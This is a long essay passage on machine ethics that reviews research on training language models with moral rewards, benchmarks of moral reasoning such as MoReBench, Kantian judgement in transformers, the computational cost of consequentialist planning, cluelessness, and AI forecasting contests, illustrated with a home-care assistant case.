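The company still sets limits on the judgement it leaves to the model. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, points out that Claude may disagree openly or refuse a harmful request, while other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment. The study uses the term "moral compression" for turning many moral vocabularies and live disputes into a portable principle, a score or an ordered list. Compression makes the training possible, because a developer can't rank answers without some standard. But much of the moral judgement then happens before training, when people at the company choose the principles and thresholds.

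### Training on utilitarian and deontological rewards

A developer who wants a model to apply a particular moral theory can build that theory into the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with a language model that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against another player. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. The table uses typical payoffs for illustration.

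| Agent | Other player | Agent's own payoff | Total for both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 |

In a single round, an agent gets a higher payoff for itself by defecting, whatever the other player does. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined payoff. With these payoffs, cooperating earns a higher utilitarian reward even against a player who defects, because the total is 5 rather than 2. The deontological reward did not depend on payoffs. It penalised the agent for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round, but not for retaliating against one who had defected.

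Tennant and colleagues found that the model could learn moral strategies from these rewards, and that a model first trained to be selfish could unlearn its selfish strategy. Some of the strategies also carried over to games the model had not trained on. Each reward is a short formula that anyone can read and criticise, unlike the preferences of thousands of raters.

But the agent trained on the utilitarian reward also cooperated in a game where cooperating lowered the total. Its training could not distinguish "maximise the total" from "cooperate", because both always lead to the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent's behaviour in the new game fits "cooperate" better. A developer who saw only the training results could have mistaken the agent for a utilitarian.

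*MoralReason* (2025) argues that success in the experiment's test games is weak evidence of generalisation because those games were so similar to the training game. It also objects that rewarding only the final choice leaves the model's reasoning unexamined, and its own method trains that reasoning.

The deontological reward is also a long way from Kant's theory, because the researchers chose the rule against betrayal themselves and the model never tested a maxim. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) comes a little closer. It uses an idea from economics called *homo moralis*, an agent who cares partly about their own payoff and partly about what they would get if everyone acted as they do. In its simplest form, where *x* is the agent's choice, *y* is the other player's choice and π is the agent's payoff, the agent maximises

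$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the universal case. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4κ, so the agent cooperates when κ is above one half. The researchers calculated the best choices for a selfish agent and for a moral one, and used them to train OpenAI's GPT-4o, so nobody had to label the examples by hand. The formula still measures how good the universal case would be for the agent, so a rule consequentialist might accept it more readily than a Kantian would.

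Models without such training often fail in these games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and in games where players contribute to a common fund, each with a moral context. The agents often did not act morally even when the context was explicit, particularly when acting morally would lower their payoff. A model that can describe the right choice when asked may still make a different one in a game.

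### Grading the reasoning

Most tests of moral judgement compare a machine's verdict with people's, but *MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning behind the verdict. It uses 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system either advises somebody or acts alone. For each scenario, one of 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and another reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to the answer) to +3 (critically important). In the home-care case, an expert might give +3 to noticing that the patient may have a medical reason for stopping the drug, and −3 to advising the assistant to lie to her son.

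Another language model checked the reasoning of 14 models against these criteria on 500 of the scenarios. In its worst category, the checker scored about 76 on a scale where 100 means complete agreement with human graders. The table gives the percentage of criteria that the models satisfied. A model satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes.

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
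|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Explaining how considerations bear on each other | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helping the person find a way forward | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at reasoning about the case. Their lowest average score was for weighing considerations against each other, which is close to the skill Ross said we need when duties conflict. In one scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning omitted the risk that students who rely on the tutor could think less independently and do worse in their next tournament, which GPT-5-mini's reasoning included. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes produced a detached survey of the options and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without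 concrete steps.

In a separate check that helps interpret these scores, philosophers wrote high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the cases, with one group arguing for one conclusion and another for the opposite. The groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The criteria therefore don't seem to favour one side of a dilemma, and good reasoning can score far below the maximum. Length also affects scores. In several model families a smaller model beat the largest, possibly because it wrote out more of its reasoning and so met more criteria.

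A smaller set of 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five ethical theories, tests whether a model can reason within a named theory. The experts wrote the criteria for each scenario using only its theory. The models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian ethics and 64.8 per cent on act utilitarianism, significantly higher than their 58.0 per cent on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 per cent on contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. *MoReBench* suggests that Kantian ethics and act utilitarianism may be more common in academic writing, or that training on people's preferences may favour them.

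This is some of the most direct evidence available on whether machines can apply these theories. A model told to reason as a Kantian covered about two thirds of what a philosopher thought it should, in scenarios that no programmer had translated into logic. Singh's and Olson's programs could not have handled these scenarios without that translation. But a logic program derives its verdict from its premises, whereas a language model can mention the right considerations and still draw the wrong conclusion.

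The tested models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them with stronger ones. The newer models may not reason better about ethics. *MoReBench* found almost no correlation between its scores and the same models' results in mathematics, coding, general knowledge or user preference.

### Transformers and Kantian judgement

Sanwoolu, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* (2025) that language models already have something that can perform the function of judgement in Kant's theory. She accepts that machines are not moral agents in Kant's sense, but claims they can still apply the universal law test, provided they can form maxims that include the morally relevant facts.

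She first needs an account of how people do this, and she takes it from recent interpreters of Kant. Suppose someone has promised to give Toby $5,000. Their first maxim is to keep their promises. When they take into account that Toby forced them to promise, they revise the maxim to something like "I may break promises made under duress", which they can test in turn. Judgement is the ability to go back and forth between principles and facts, using general principles to notice which facts matter and revising the principles in light of those facts.

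Sanwoolu finds a counterpart in the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and updates the list using the words around it, a process called self-attention. In simplified form, the new list for word *i* is a weighted sum:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *v*ⱼ is a list of numbers computed from word *j*, and the weight *a*ᵢⱼ controls how much word *j* contributes. The weights for each word add up to 1, and the network recalculates them for every sentence. "Speak" shows which meaning of "lies" is intended in "Speak no lies", and "down" does the same in "He lies down". Sanwoolu argues that placing a word under the right meaning is equivalent to what Kant called judgement, and that this suggests a transformer could place an act under the right maxim.

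Sanwoolu tried this on Google's Gemini. She told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim and whether it could be universalised. Gemini's first maxim was that Harry would use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy, which failed the test. When she asked for alternatives, it produced three, including "I will use this inefficient oven because I cannot afford a more efficient one". Sanwoolu sees this as sensitivity to context, since she had not mentioned money. But she concedes that Gemini's reasoning was about harmful effects such as depleted resources, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in Harry's will. She calls the result at best a simulation, driven by statistical patterns.

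The example shows that a language model can propose maxims, which no earlier Kantian program could do. It is less convincing evidence of judgement, because Sanwoolu had already picked out the most important fact by including the word "inefficient" in her question. Gemini also had no way to tell which of its maxims Harry had actually acted on, and that is the one the test applies to.

The argument from self-attention has a similar gap. Moral judgement in language probably requires using context to tell one meaning of "lies" from another, but every transformer does this, including those that give terrible moral answers. To find out whether a particular model has learned to pick out morally relevant facts, we therefore have to test it on real cases rather than rely on its architecture.

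Sanwoolu proposes training a model by letting it observe how a Kantian agent behaves and infer what the agent values. Kant's example of the honest shopkeeper shows why this is difficult. A shopkeeper who never overcharges may be honest on principle or because cheating would drive customers away, and he behaves the same way in either case. The training would therefore have to include the agent's reasoning as well as their conduct.

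### Would a machine notice the right similarities?

McDowell thought that teaching by example works because pupils and teachers share a human nature and a way of life. They have all been ill, felt embarrassed and kept secrets. When a teacher says that reading a sister's diary was wrong, the pupil sees at once that reading her messages would be wrong too, and does not conclude that the wrong lay in touching paper. A machine has none of this background, so it may learn a different pattern from the one we meant, as the Dreyfus brothers feared. This happened even in a very simple game, where the utilitarian agent went on cooperating when doing so lowered the total payoff.

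*Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that every way of building a moral machine, including deep neural networks, has limits. It holds that attempts to understand ethics computationally lack a clear grasp of ethics in practice.

One reply is that the same objection would have ruled out learning a language, yet language models use words like "and" as we do. People have written a great deal about being ill and keeping secrets. A network trained on that writing has not lived through any of it, but it starts with a very large record of which situations people treat as alike. The designers of the game-playing agents might have started without such a record if they had used a blank network.

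The record is thinnest where people rarely write things down, or where a situation is new. A patient's tone of voice when she says "don't tell my son" might make any experienced nurse stop and ask another question, but few nurses have described that tone. The objection therefore gives developers a reason to expect mistakes in particular places. They can look for those mistakes and correct the ones they find, as parents do with children. But somebody is usually there to notice when a child generalises wrongly, and there may be nobody to notice when an assistant does so alone with a confused patient.

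### Learning an "ought" from what people say

A machine might learn the exact pattern in people's moral judgements and still go wrong if the people were wrong. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that no set of facts about what people do or approve of implies what anyone *ought* to do. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned successfully from Twitter users in 2016 and so was soon repeating their racist remarks.

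Kim and colleagues argue that choosing the teachers more carefully would not remove bias, because ordinary decent people have unconscious biases and studies have found that professional ethicists are vulnerable to them too. A designer needs a moral standard to decide which data are good enough, and learning that standard from the same data would be circular. Adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" would close the logical gap, but that premise would itself need justification.

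Their solution is a hybrid in which ethical theory provides the principles and learning is used only to check facts. For each of the machine's action plans, which have the same form as in Hooker and Kim's work, the principles generate a test proposition, a statement that must be true for the action to be ethical. For example, a self-driving car may be about to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. The utilitarian principle requires that no other permissible action would do more good. In some countries drivers expect cars to pull out and make room for them, while in others pulling out would cause a crash. The system can learn from data which kind of country it is in. People's opinions about good driving are used here to predict what other drivers will do, not to decide what is right.

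This keeps the facts and the principles apart, but it also stops examples from correcting a badly stated principle. In another case from Kim and colleagues, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Not braking would mean hitting the pedestrian, which the principle against interfering with other people's plans forbids. Braking is allowed because the driver behind might avoid a collision, even if this is improbable. They conclude that the car should brake, which is surely right in most cases. But the argument would be the same if a fatal crash behind were almost certain and the pedestrian could expect only a serious injury. Many people would see that verdict as a reason to change the principle, but the hybrid does not take their reaction into account.

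A defender of learning can also question how much the gap between "is" and "ought" matters here. The gap is a problem for arguments that derive moral conclusions from facts about what people approve of, and a network trained on examples isn't making such an argument. Children also learn "cruel" and "fair" from what the people around them say, and some of them grow up to criticise those people. They can do this partly because the examples conflict. Someone taught that cruelty is wrong, but also taught to laugh at a disabled neighbour, can see that one lesson must go. A language model's training text likewise contains both prejudices and centuries of argument against them.

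This reply shows only that learners can reach better views than their teachers had. When lessons conflict, which one a model gives up depends on further training that people design. Rawls's method of working from both ends seems a better way to resolve these conflicts than Delphi's crowd judgements or Kim and colleagues' fixed principles, because it lets principles and verdicts correct each other, though it doesn't specify who should make the corrections.

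### Competence or imitation

A model's answers may nearly always be good because it takes account of what matters, or because it has seen many similar questions and produces the kind of answer that usually follows. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral *performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organs for transplant. Before relying on it, a hospital would want evidence that the model will still decide well for patients unlike those in the tests.

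Current tests are not well suited to providing this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that the tests mostly check whether a model's judgements match people's. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues object that they rely too much on prepackaged scenarios. If a test question states that the patient asked for secrecy, has a heart condition and seems confused, the model doesn't have to notice these details itself.

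Reading a model's reasoning is of limited help, because the steps it writes out before answering could also be an imitation of good reasoning. *MoReBench* compared the scores of models' written reasoning with the scores of their final answers and found a correlation of 0.21, which rose to a moderate 0.47 after correcting for length. With so few models, the higher figure could still be due to chance. For commercial models, the researchers usually saw only a summary of the reasoning.

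Haas and colleagues recommend a combination of adversarial and confirmatory tests. In the home-care case, a tester could change one fact at a time. The model's answer should change if the patient stopped the drug on her doctor's advice, because there is then little reason to alert her son, but it should stay the same if only her name or street is different. The tester could also write cases that look like familiar ones but call for the opposite answer, so that a model relying on the resemblance would get them wrong. Delphi passed a small test of this kind with its three answers about the bear.

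Haas and colleagues point out two difficulties for testers. Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, so varying one fact at a time covers only a small part of what a model has to handle. People in different cultures also disagree about the right answer, which matters for a system used worldwide. For example, whether the assistant should tell a son about his mother's health may depend on how families in that place make medical decisions. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* finds that different tests define moral competence differently and therefore reach different conclusions about the same abilities.

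Haas and colleagues' definition requires the relevant considerations to make the difference to a model's output, and testers can check this by changing those considerations. It does not require moral agency, so a model could meet it even if Sanwoolu is right, in the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, that acting like a moral agent does not make a machine one. Suppose a model's answers kept changing when they should, and only then, across cases nobody had prepared it for. Some philosophers would still say that no test could show more than imitation, but that would give a hospital no reason to expect the model to fail on the next case.

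## Whether a machine can foresee consequences well enough

A model could give excellent answers to every case people describe to it and still do harm because it mispredicts the effects of its own acts. Such errors matter most to consequentialists. The home-care calculation used invented probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that telling the son would get the patient back on her heart drug. A real assistant would have to estimate those chances itself. It would also have to search through its possible acts, work out what each would cause, and deal somehow with effects that continue long after anyone can trace them.

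### Searching the options

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, works out how quickly a moral problem gets harder as it gets bigger. He first simplifies the problem by giving the machine an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly reports the moral value of any plan, so the machine never has to predict anything. The machine can then find the best of *n* acts with *n* queries, one for each act.

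The trouble starts when the machine can combine acts. The home-care assistant could urge the patient to see her doctor, ring the pharmacist and remind her every morning. Two acts together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values, just as two helpful drugs can be dangerous in combination. The machine therefore has to query every combination. Each act is either in the plan or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans, leaving out the plan of doing nothing. Order can matter as well, since telling the son before speaking to the patient is different from telling him afterwards. The number of ordered plans is

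$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

| Acts available | Queries to choose one act | Queries to choose the best set | Queries if order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

At one query a second, finding the best set from 30 acts would take 34 years. A faster computer helps less than one might expect, because each extra act doubles the work. At a billion queries a second, 50 acts would take 13 days and 60 acts about 37 years. (Stenseke's text has 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

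These figures are for the worst case and for a machine that must find the exact best plan. In that case, the oracle's answers have no pattern, so knowing the value of a thousand plans doesn't help predict the value of the next. Real effects usually have some pattern. If the acts don't affect one another, 30 queries are enough, because the machine can include every act with a positive value. If the acts interact only in pairs, the machine can learn all the interactions with 465 queries, and an ordinary computer could then calculate which of the billion plans is best.

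Stenseke points out that small problems are not a great concern, and that many problems that are hard in general can be solved quickly when some part of the input is small. A machine can also settle for a good plan instead of the best one. Delivery companies, for example, rarely find the shortest possible route for a van with 60 stops, but the routes they find are good enough to deliver the parcels. The designer then has no guarantee of how good the plan is, because for several of the problems Stenseke surveys, even getting reliably close to the best answer is intractable.

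He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is right if a perfect machine must find the exact best plan in a problem of any size, but by that standard people can't be perfect either, unless brains can do something that computers cannot. An act utilitarian can accept the conclusion and still hold that the best plan is the right one, even if machines, like people, sometimes fail to find it.

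### Working out what causes what

Without an oracle, the machine needs a model of causes. A common choice is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a small table of probabilities for each variable. Stenseke gives an example with eight yes-or-no variables about a runaway trolley, including whether it is raining, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. The probability of any complete combination is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes:

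$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{causes of } x_i)$$

The difficulty of calculating with a network depends on its shape. In a chain, where each event has one cause, the work grows in proportion to *nv*², where *n* is the number of variables and *v* is the number of values each can take. A chain of 20 yes-or-no variables therefore needs roughly 80 steps. But when many variables affect many others, exact calculation is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

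Approximation with a guaranteed error bound is NP-hard too, though it becomes tractable if no probability in the network is close to zero. This exception is of little help in ethics, because some of the outcomes that matter most, such as a fatal reaction to a drug, are very unlikely. A designer can also simplify the network, but as Stenseke notes, a simpler network may no longer match reality.

All this assumes that somebody already has the right network, which records of past cases may not reveal. Suppose 80 per cent of patients in close families resume a drug and 40 per cent in distant families do, whether or not a relative is told. Suppose also that assistants have told relatives mostly in close families, so that 90 per cent of patients whose relatives know come from close families, but only 10 per cent of those whose relatives don't know. Then 76 per cent of patients whose relatives know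 resume the drug, compared with 44 per cent of the others. An assistant that learned from these records would predict that telling a relative makes a patient much more likely to resume the drug. A trial that decided at random whom to tell would expose the mistake, but a hospital can't run a trial of every act that might do harm.

The assistant also lacks some of the information it needs. Cloos's household planner always had the exact state of the home, but a real assistant may detect only that a pill has left the dispenser. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the machine keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it after each observation. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent probability that the patient is taking her drug again. The pill would be gone 95 per cent of the time if she is, and 30 per cent of the time if she is throwing pills away. When the assistant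 detects that the pill is gone, the probability rises to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.15), or 76 per cent.

A planner of this kind can work out when to ask her, because it considers how much an answer would improve later decisions. But its plan has to cover every possible sequence of acts and observations. With three possible acts and two possible observations a day, there are about 280,000 sequences in a week and more than 10²³ in a month. Finding the best plan for a fixed period is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than any in NP. If the period has no end, the problem is undecidable, which means no program can solve every case.

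Stenseke sensibly concludes from these results that methods for planning under uncertainty work when the environment has regularities they can exploit. Go and chess have simple boards and clear results, and a program can lose a million games while it learns. But a home-care assistant can't learn which secrets to reveal through that kind of trial and error, because its mistakes could harm people.

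### Effects without end

Even an assistant that predicted the next month perfectly would foresee very little of what its actions cause. Lenman's *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000) bases an objection to consequentialism on this. Many of the most important acts, such as killing someone or having a child, affect which people will exist, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly. These people will affect who exists after them, and this continues for as long as there are people. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* describe the foreseeable consequences as "a drop in the ocean". If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, it seems that we have no idea which acts are right.

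In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Greaves points out that the difference between what this child does in a lifetime and what the other child would have done is likely to matter far more than helping the old lady cross.

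G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart both suggested that remote effects die away, like ripples on a pond, but the effects of a different person's existence do not. Another hope is that the good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves replies with the mathematics of random walks. If each of *n* independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is roughly

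$$E|S_n| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

After a million effects, the total is typically about 800 units from zero, in either direction. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than not helping her.

The effects do cancel in expectation, however. We can tell a story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be two possible futures, and *p* the probability that helping leads to the first and not helping to the second. If the reverse is equally probable, these possibilities contribute nothing to the difference in expected value:

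$$p\,[V(E_1) - V(E_2)] + p\,[V(E_2) - V(E_1)] = 0$$

The expected value of an act then depends only on its foreseeable effects, and a program doesn't have to simulate the twenty-second century.

Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle leads to contradictions if applied without restriction. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if they are ten colours including red, it is a tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true, because doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. The two stories about the dictator match in every detail, which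 makes them a good case for applying a restricted version. This seems right, although nobody has stated exactly where the principle applies.

Greaves thinks a different kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, is more serious. In these cases we have some reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be better and others to expect them to be worse, with no clear way to weigh them. For example, charities that hand out bednets prevent children from dying of malaria. Saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments don't mirror each other as the dictator stories do, so there is no reason to give them equal weight.

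A program can represent uncertainty about indirect effects with a range of probabilities. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is 10 units, and the indirect effect is either +30 or −30. If any probability of +30 from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable, the expected value of donating lies between −2 and 22, compared with 0 for not donating. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some other act does better on *every* probability in the range, so both donating and not donating are permissible. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no other act does better on *any* probability in the range, so neither is permissible. A program that stores only one probability will always produce a ranking, without showing that the ranking changes within the reasonable range. A more informative program would report this.

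*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Dorsey (2012) defends consequentialism more directly in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, arguing that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge should trouble people who believe in a real world. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether we can reliably track it. These two replies defend consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, but somebody building a machine also needs a decision procedure, and the replies don't supply one for complex cases.

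Machines might meet complex cases more often than individual people do. A nurse telling a patient's son about a missed drug is a single event. But if a company puts the same assistant in a million homes, the assistant's policy could change how far patients in general confide in machines, or how much care families leave to them. There are reasonable arguments for and against those changes. However, a policy that runs in a million homes also produces a lot of evidence about its medium-term effects. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that we can know certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even when we can't trace the consequences of a single act.

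### How well machines forecast

Forecasting contests, unlike complexity theory, can measure how well machines predict ordinary events over weeks or months. The human benchmark is often superforecasters, people who have predicted far more accurately than most over many questions.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from sources such as economic statistics, and market questions come from prediction platforms where people bet or forecast. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, made by the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. It splits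 a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models.

The institute adds that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions to clients. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post, calculates that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten those prices by a statistically convincing margin. The median superforecaster hadn't either, so this doesn't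 show that people are better. A machine predicting what will happen in a patient's home, however, would have no market price to copy.

Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, also compares a team of the best bots with a team of its professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores below, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better.

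| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But the gap between the teams had almost closed in about a year, so an argument against machine ethics can no longer assume that computers are poor at predicting human affairs.

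Most of these questions ask whether something will happen, but an agent choosing between acts needs to know what will happen *if* it does each of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in the institute's tests about a year earlier. The staff thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but had no recent measurement.

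Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. As in the example above, patients whose sons know about missed doses may be more likely to resume a drug because their families are closer, but the assistant needs to know what *telling* the son would change. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Researchers can't do this with real patients, so evidence from the game will be indirect. There is even less evidence about forecasts over decades, because people are unwilling to wait that long for the results.

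### Questions nobody has posed

Somebody has to pose a question before a forecasting system can answer it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a system from the company FutureSearch. The blogger wanted to know whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed, but forecasters need precise questions, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a probability of 7 per cent. It generated several subsidiary questions by itself, such as whether people would use nasal sprays regularly for a mild illness and whether homes could adopt air-cleaning technology on a large scale, but only after the blogger had chosen the outcome to predict.

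An agent has to choose for itself which outcomes to consider. Suppose the assistant can estimate very well whether the patient will resume her drug within a month if it tells her son. It may still never consider whether she will stop mentioning her falls. That effect could matter more than the drug, but the expected-utility calculation gives it no weight if it isn't among the outcomes. Correcting the forecast about the drug from 70 per cent to 68 would not fix that omission.

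Tournaments leave out this part of the work almost entirely. Their organisers choose events that people can check by a set date, and the forecasters usually cannot influence the outcome. But the assistant's acts change what the patient does next and what she lets the assistant see. Some of the effects that matter most to her, such as feeling watched in her own home, may never appear in any record.

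There are signs that machines can notice some of the relevant questions and considerations. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future. He sells such a system, and the article gives no test results. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with another AI forecasting company says that AI agents sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make, but that people have the same problem. In *MoReBench*, the models of 2025 met on average about half of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, working from scenarios that were already written down.

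The Metaculus Cup tests how well a system forecasts the answers to questions it is given, so researchers would need a separate test of whether it can identify which effects of a plan are worth forecasting. They could give it a plan that somebody carried out, ask it to list those effects, and compare its list with what later turned out to matter.

### Rules of thumb and calculation

Consequentialists have long replied to doubts about prediction by saying that an agent should mostly follow rules of thumb and calculate only in special cases. The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known version in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles such as "keep your promises" without working out the consequences. At the critical level, we use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles, and to decide what to do when they conflict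 or plainly don't fit. Hare placed real people somewhere between two imagined figures, an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" who could manage only intuitive thinking.

A machine might be justified in calculating consequences more often than a person, because it has no fear or self-interest of the human kind to distort the calculation and can do more arithmetic in a second than a person can in a lifetime. But it has less of an advantage when information is missing, so it would still need rules, as a person does.

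Following a rule can take very little computation. Stenseke cites a 2020 study by Lindner and others, which found that the time needed to check a plan against duties about acts grows only in proportion to the plan's length, whereas checking it against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. But he adds that the machine must recognise the situations the rule covers, and that the act must be the right response in all of them. The designer therefore has to do much of the predicting beforehand. This is often an improvement. For example, a hospital can study a rule's effects on thousands of patients without having to decide in a hurry.

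The machine then needs a way to decide when to stop following the rule and calculate consequences. A fixed trigger avoids the endless regress of calculating whether to calculate. For example, the machine could calculate whenever two rules conflict or somebody's life may be in danger.

The trigger for calculating doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the patient asks the assistant to keep something private on 1,000 occasions. Keeping the confidence is best on 950 of them and loses an average of 20 points on the other 50. Calculating loses 2 points each time because of the delay and the intrusive questions, and we can generously assume that it always finds the best act. Never calculating loses 1,000 points, while always calculating loses 2,000. A trigger that goes off 100 times, including on 40 of the 50 exceptions, loses only 400 points, 200 from calculating and 200 from the ten exceptions it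 misses.

With these numbers, the assistant should calculate whenever the chance of an exception is above 10 per cent, because above that the expected loss from following the rule exceeds 2 points. But it has to estimate that chance from the information it has. If the patient says "I won't be needing those pills any more", she may mean that her doctor has changed the prescription, or that she has given up on treatment. A trigger for danger to life works only if the system recognises that the remark might be a sign of danger. Critics of codifiable ethics said no rule could supply this skill of recognising exceptions, so the two-level reply does bring back the need for judgement.

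The assistant still has to sense when something may be wrong, but this is a smaller task, and a false alarm is only a tenth as bad as a missed exception. A network could learn to do this from examples. It is hard to find out what the network misses, though, because nobody hears about the cases in which it raises no alarm. In the example, there are 900 such cases, and ten of them are exceptions. If a nurse reviewed 18 of the 900 at random, she would have only about an 18 per cent chance of finding even one exception. She would need to review around 230 to have a 95 per cent chance.

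## Whether a machine can describe acts rightly and settle conflicts of duty

How an agent describes its act matters much more to a Kantian than to a consequentialist. If the home-care assistant says nothing to the son, the effects on him and his mother are the same whether we call its silence discretion or concealment, so the act utilitarian's total doesn't change. But the universal law test applies to a maxim, which is a description of an act. The case for a Kantian machine therefore depends on whether the machine, or somebody else, can find the right description.

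### One silence, three maxims

Suppose the assistant does what the patient asked and doesn't tell her son that she has stopped taking her heart drug. At least three maxims fit this silence, each with its own circumstances and purpose. To test each one, we imagine that every home-care assistant acts on it and that families know this.

| Description of the silence | Circumstances | Purpose | If every assistant did this |
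|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a confidence | A patient asks for privacy | She can go on confiding in the assistant | Patients confide more, so the maxim passes |
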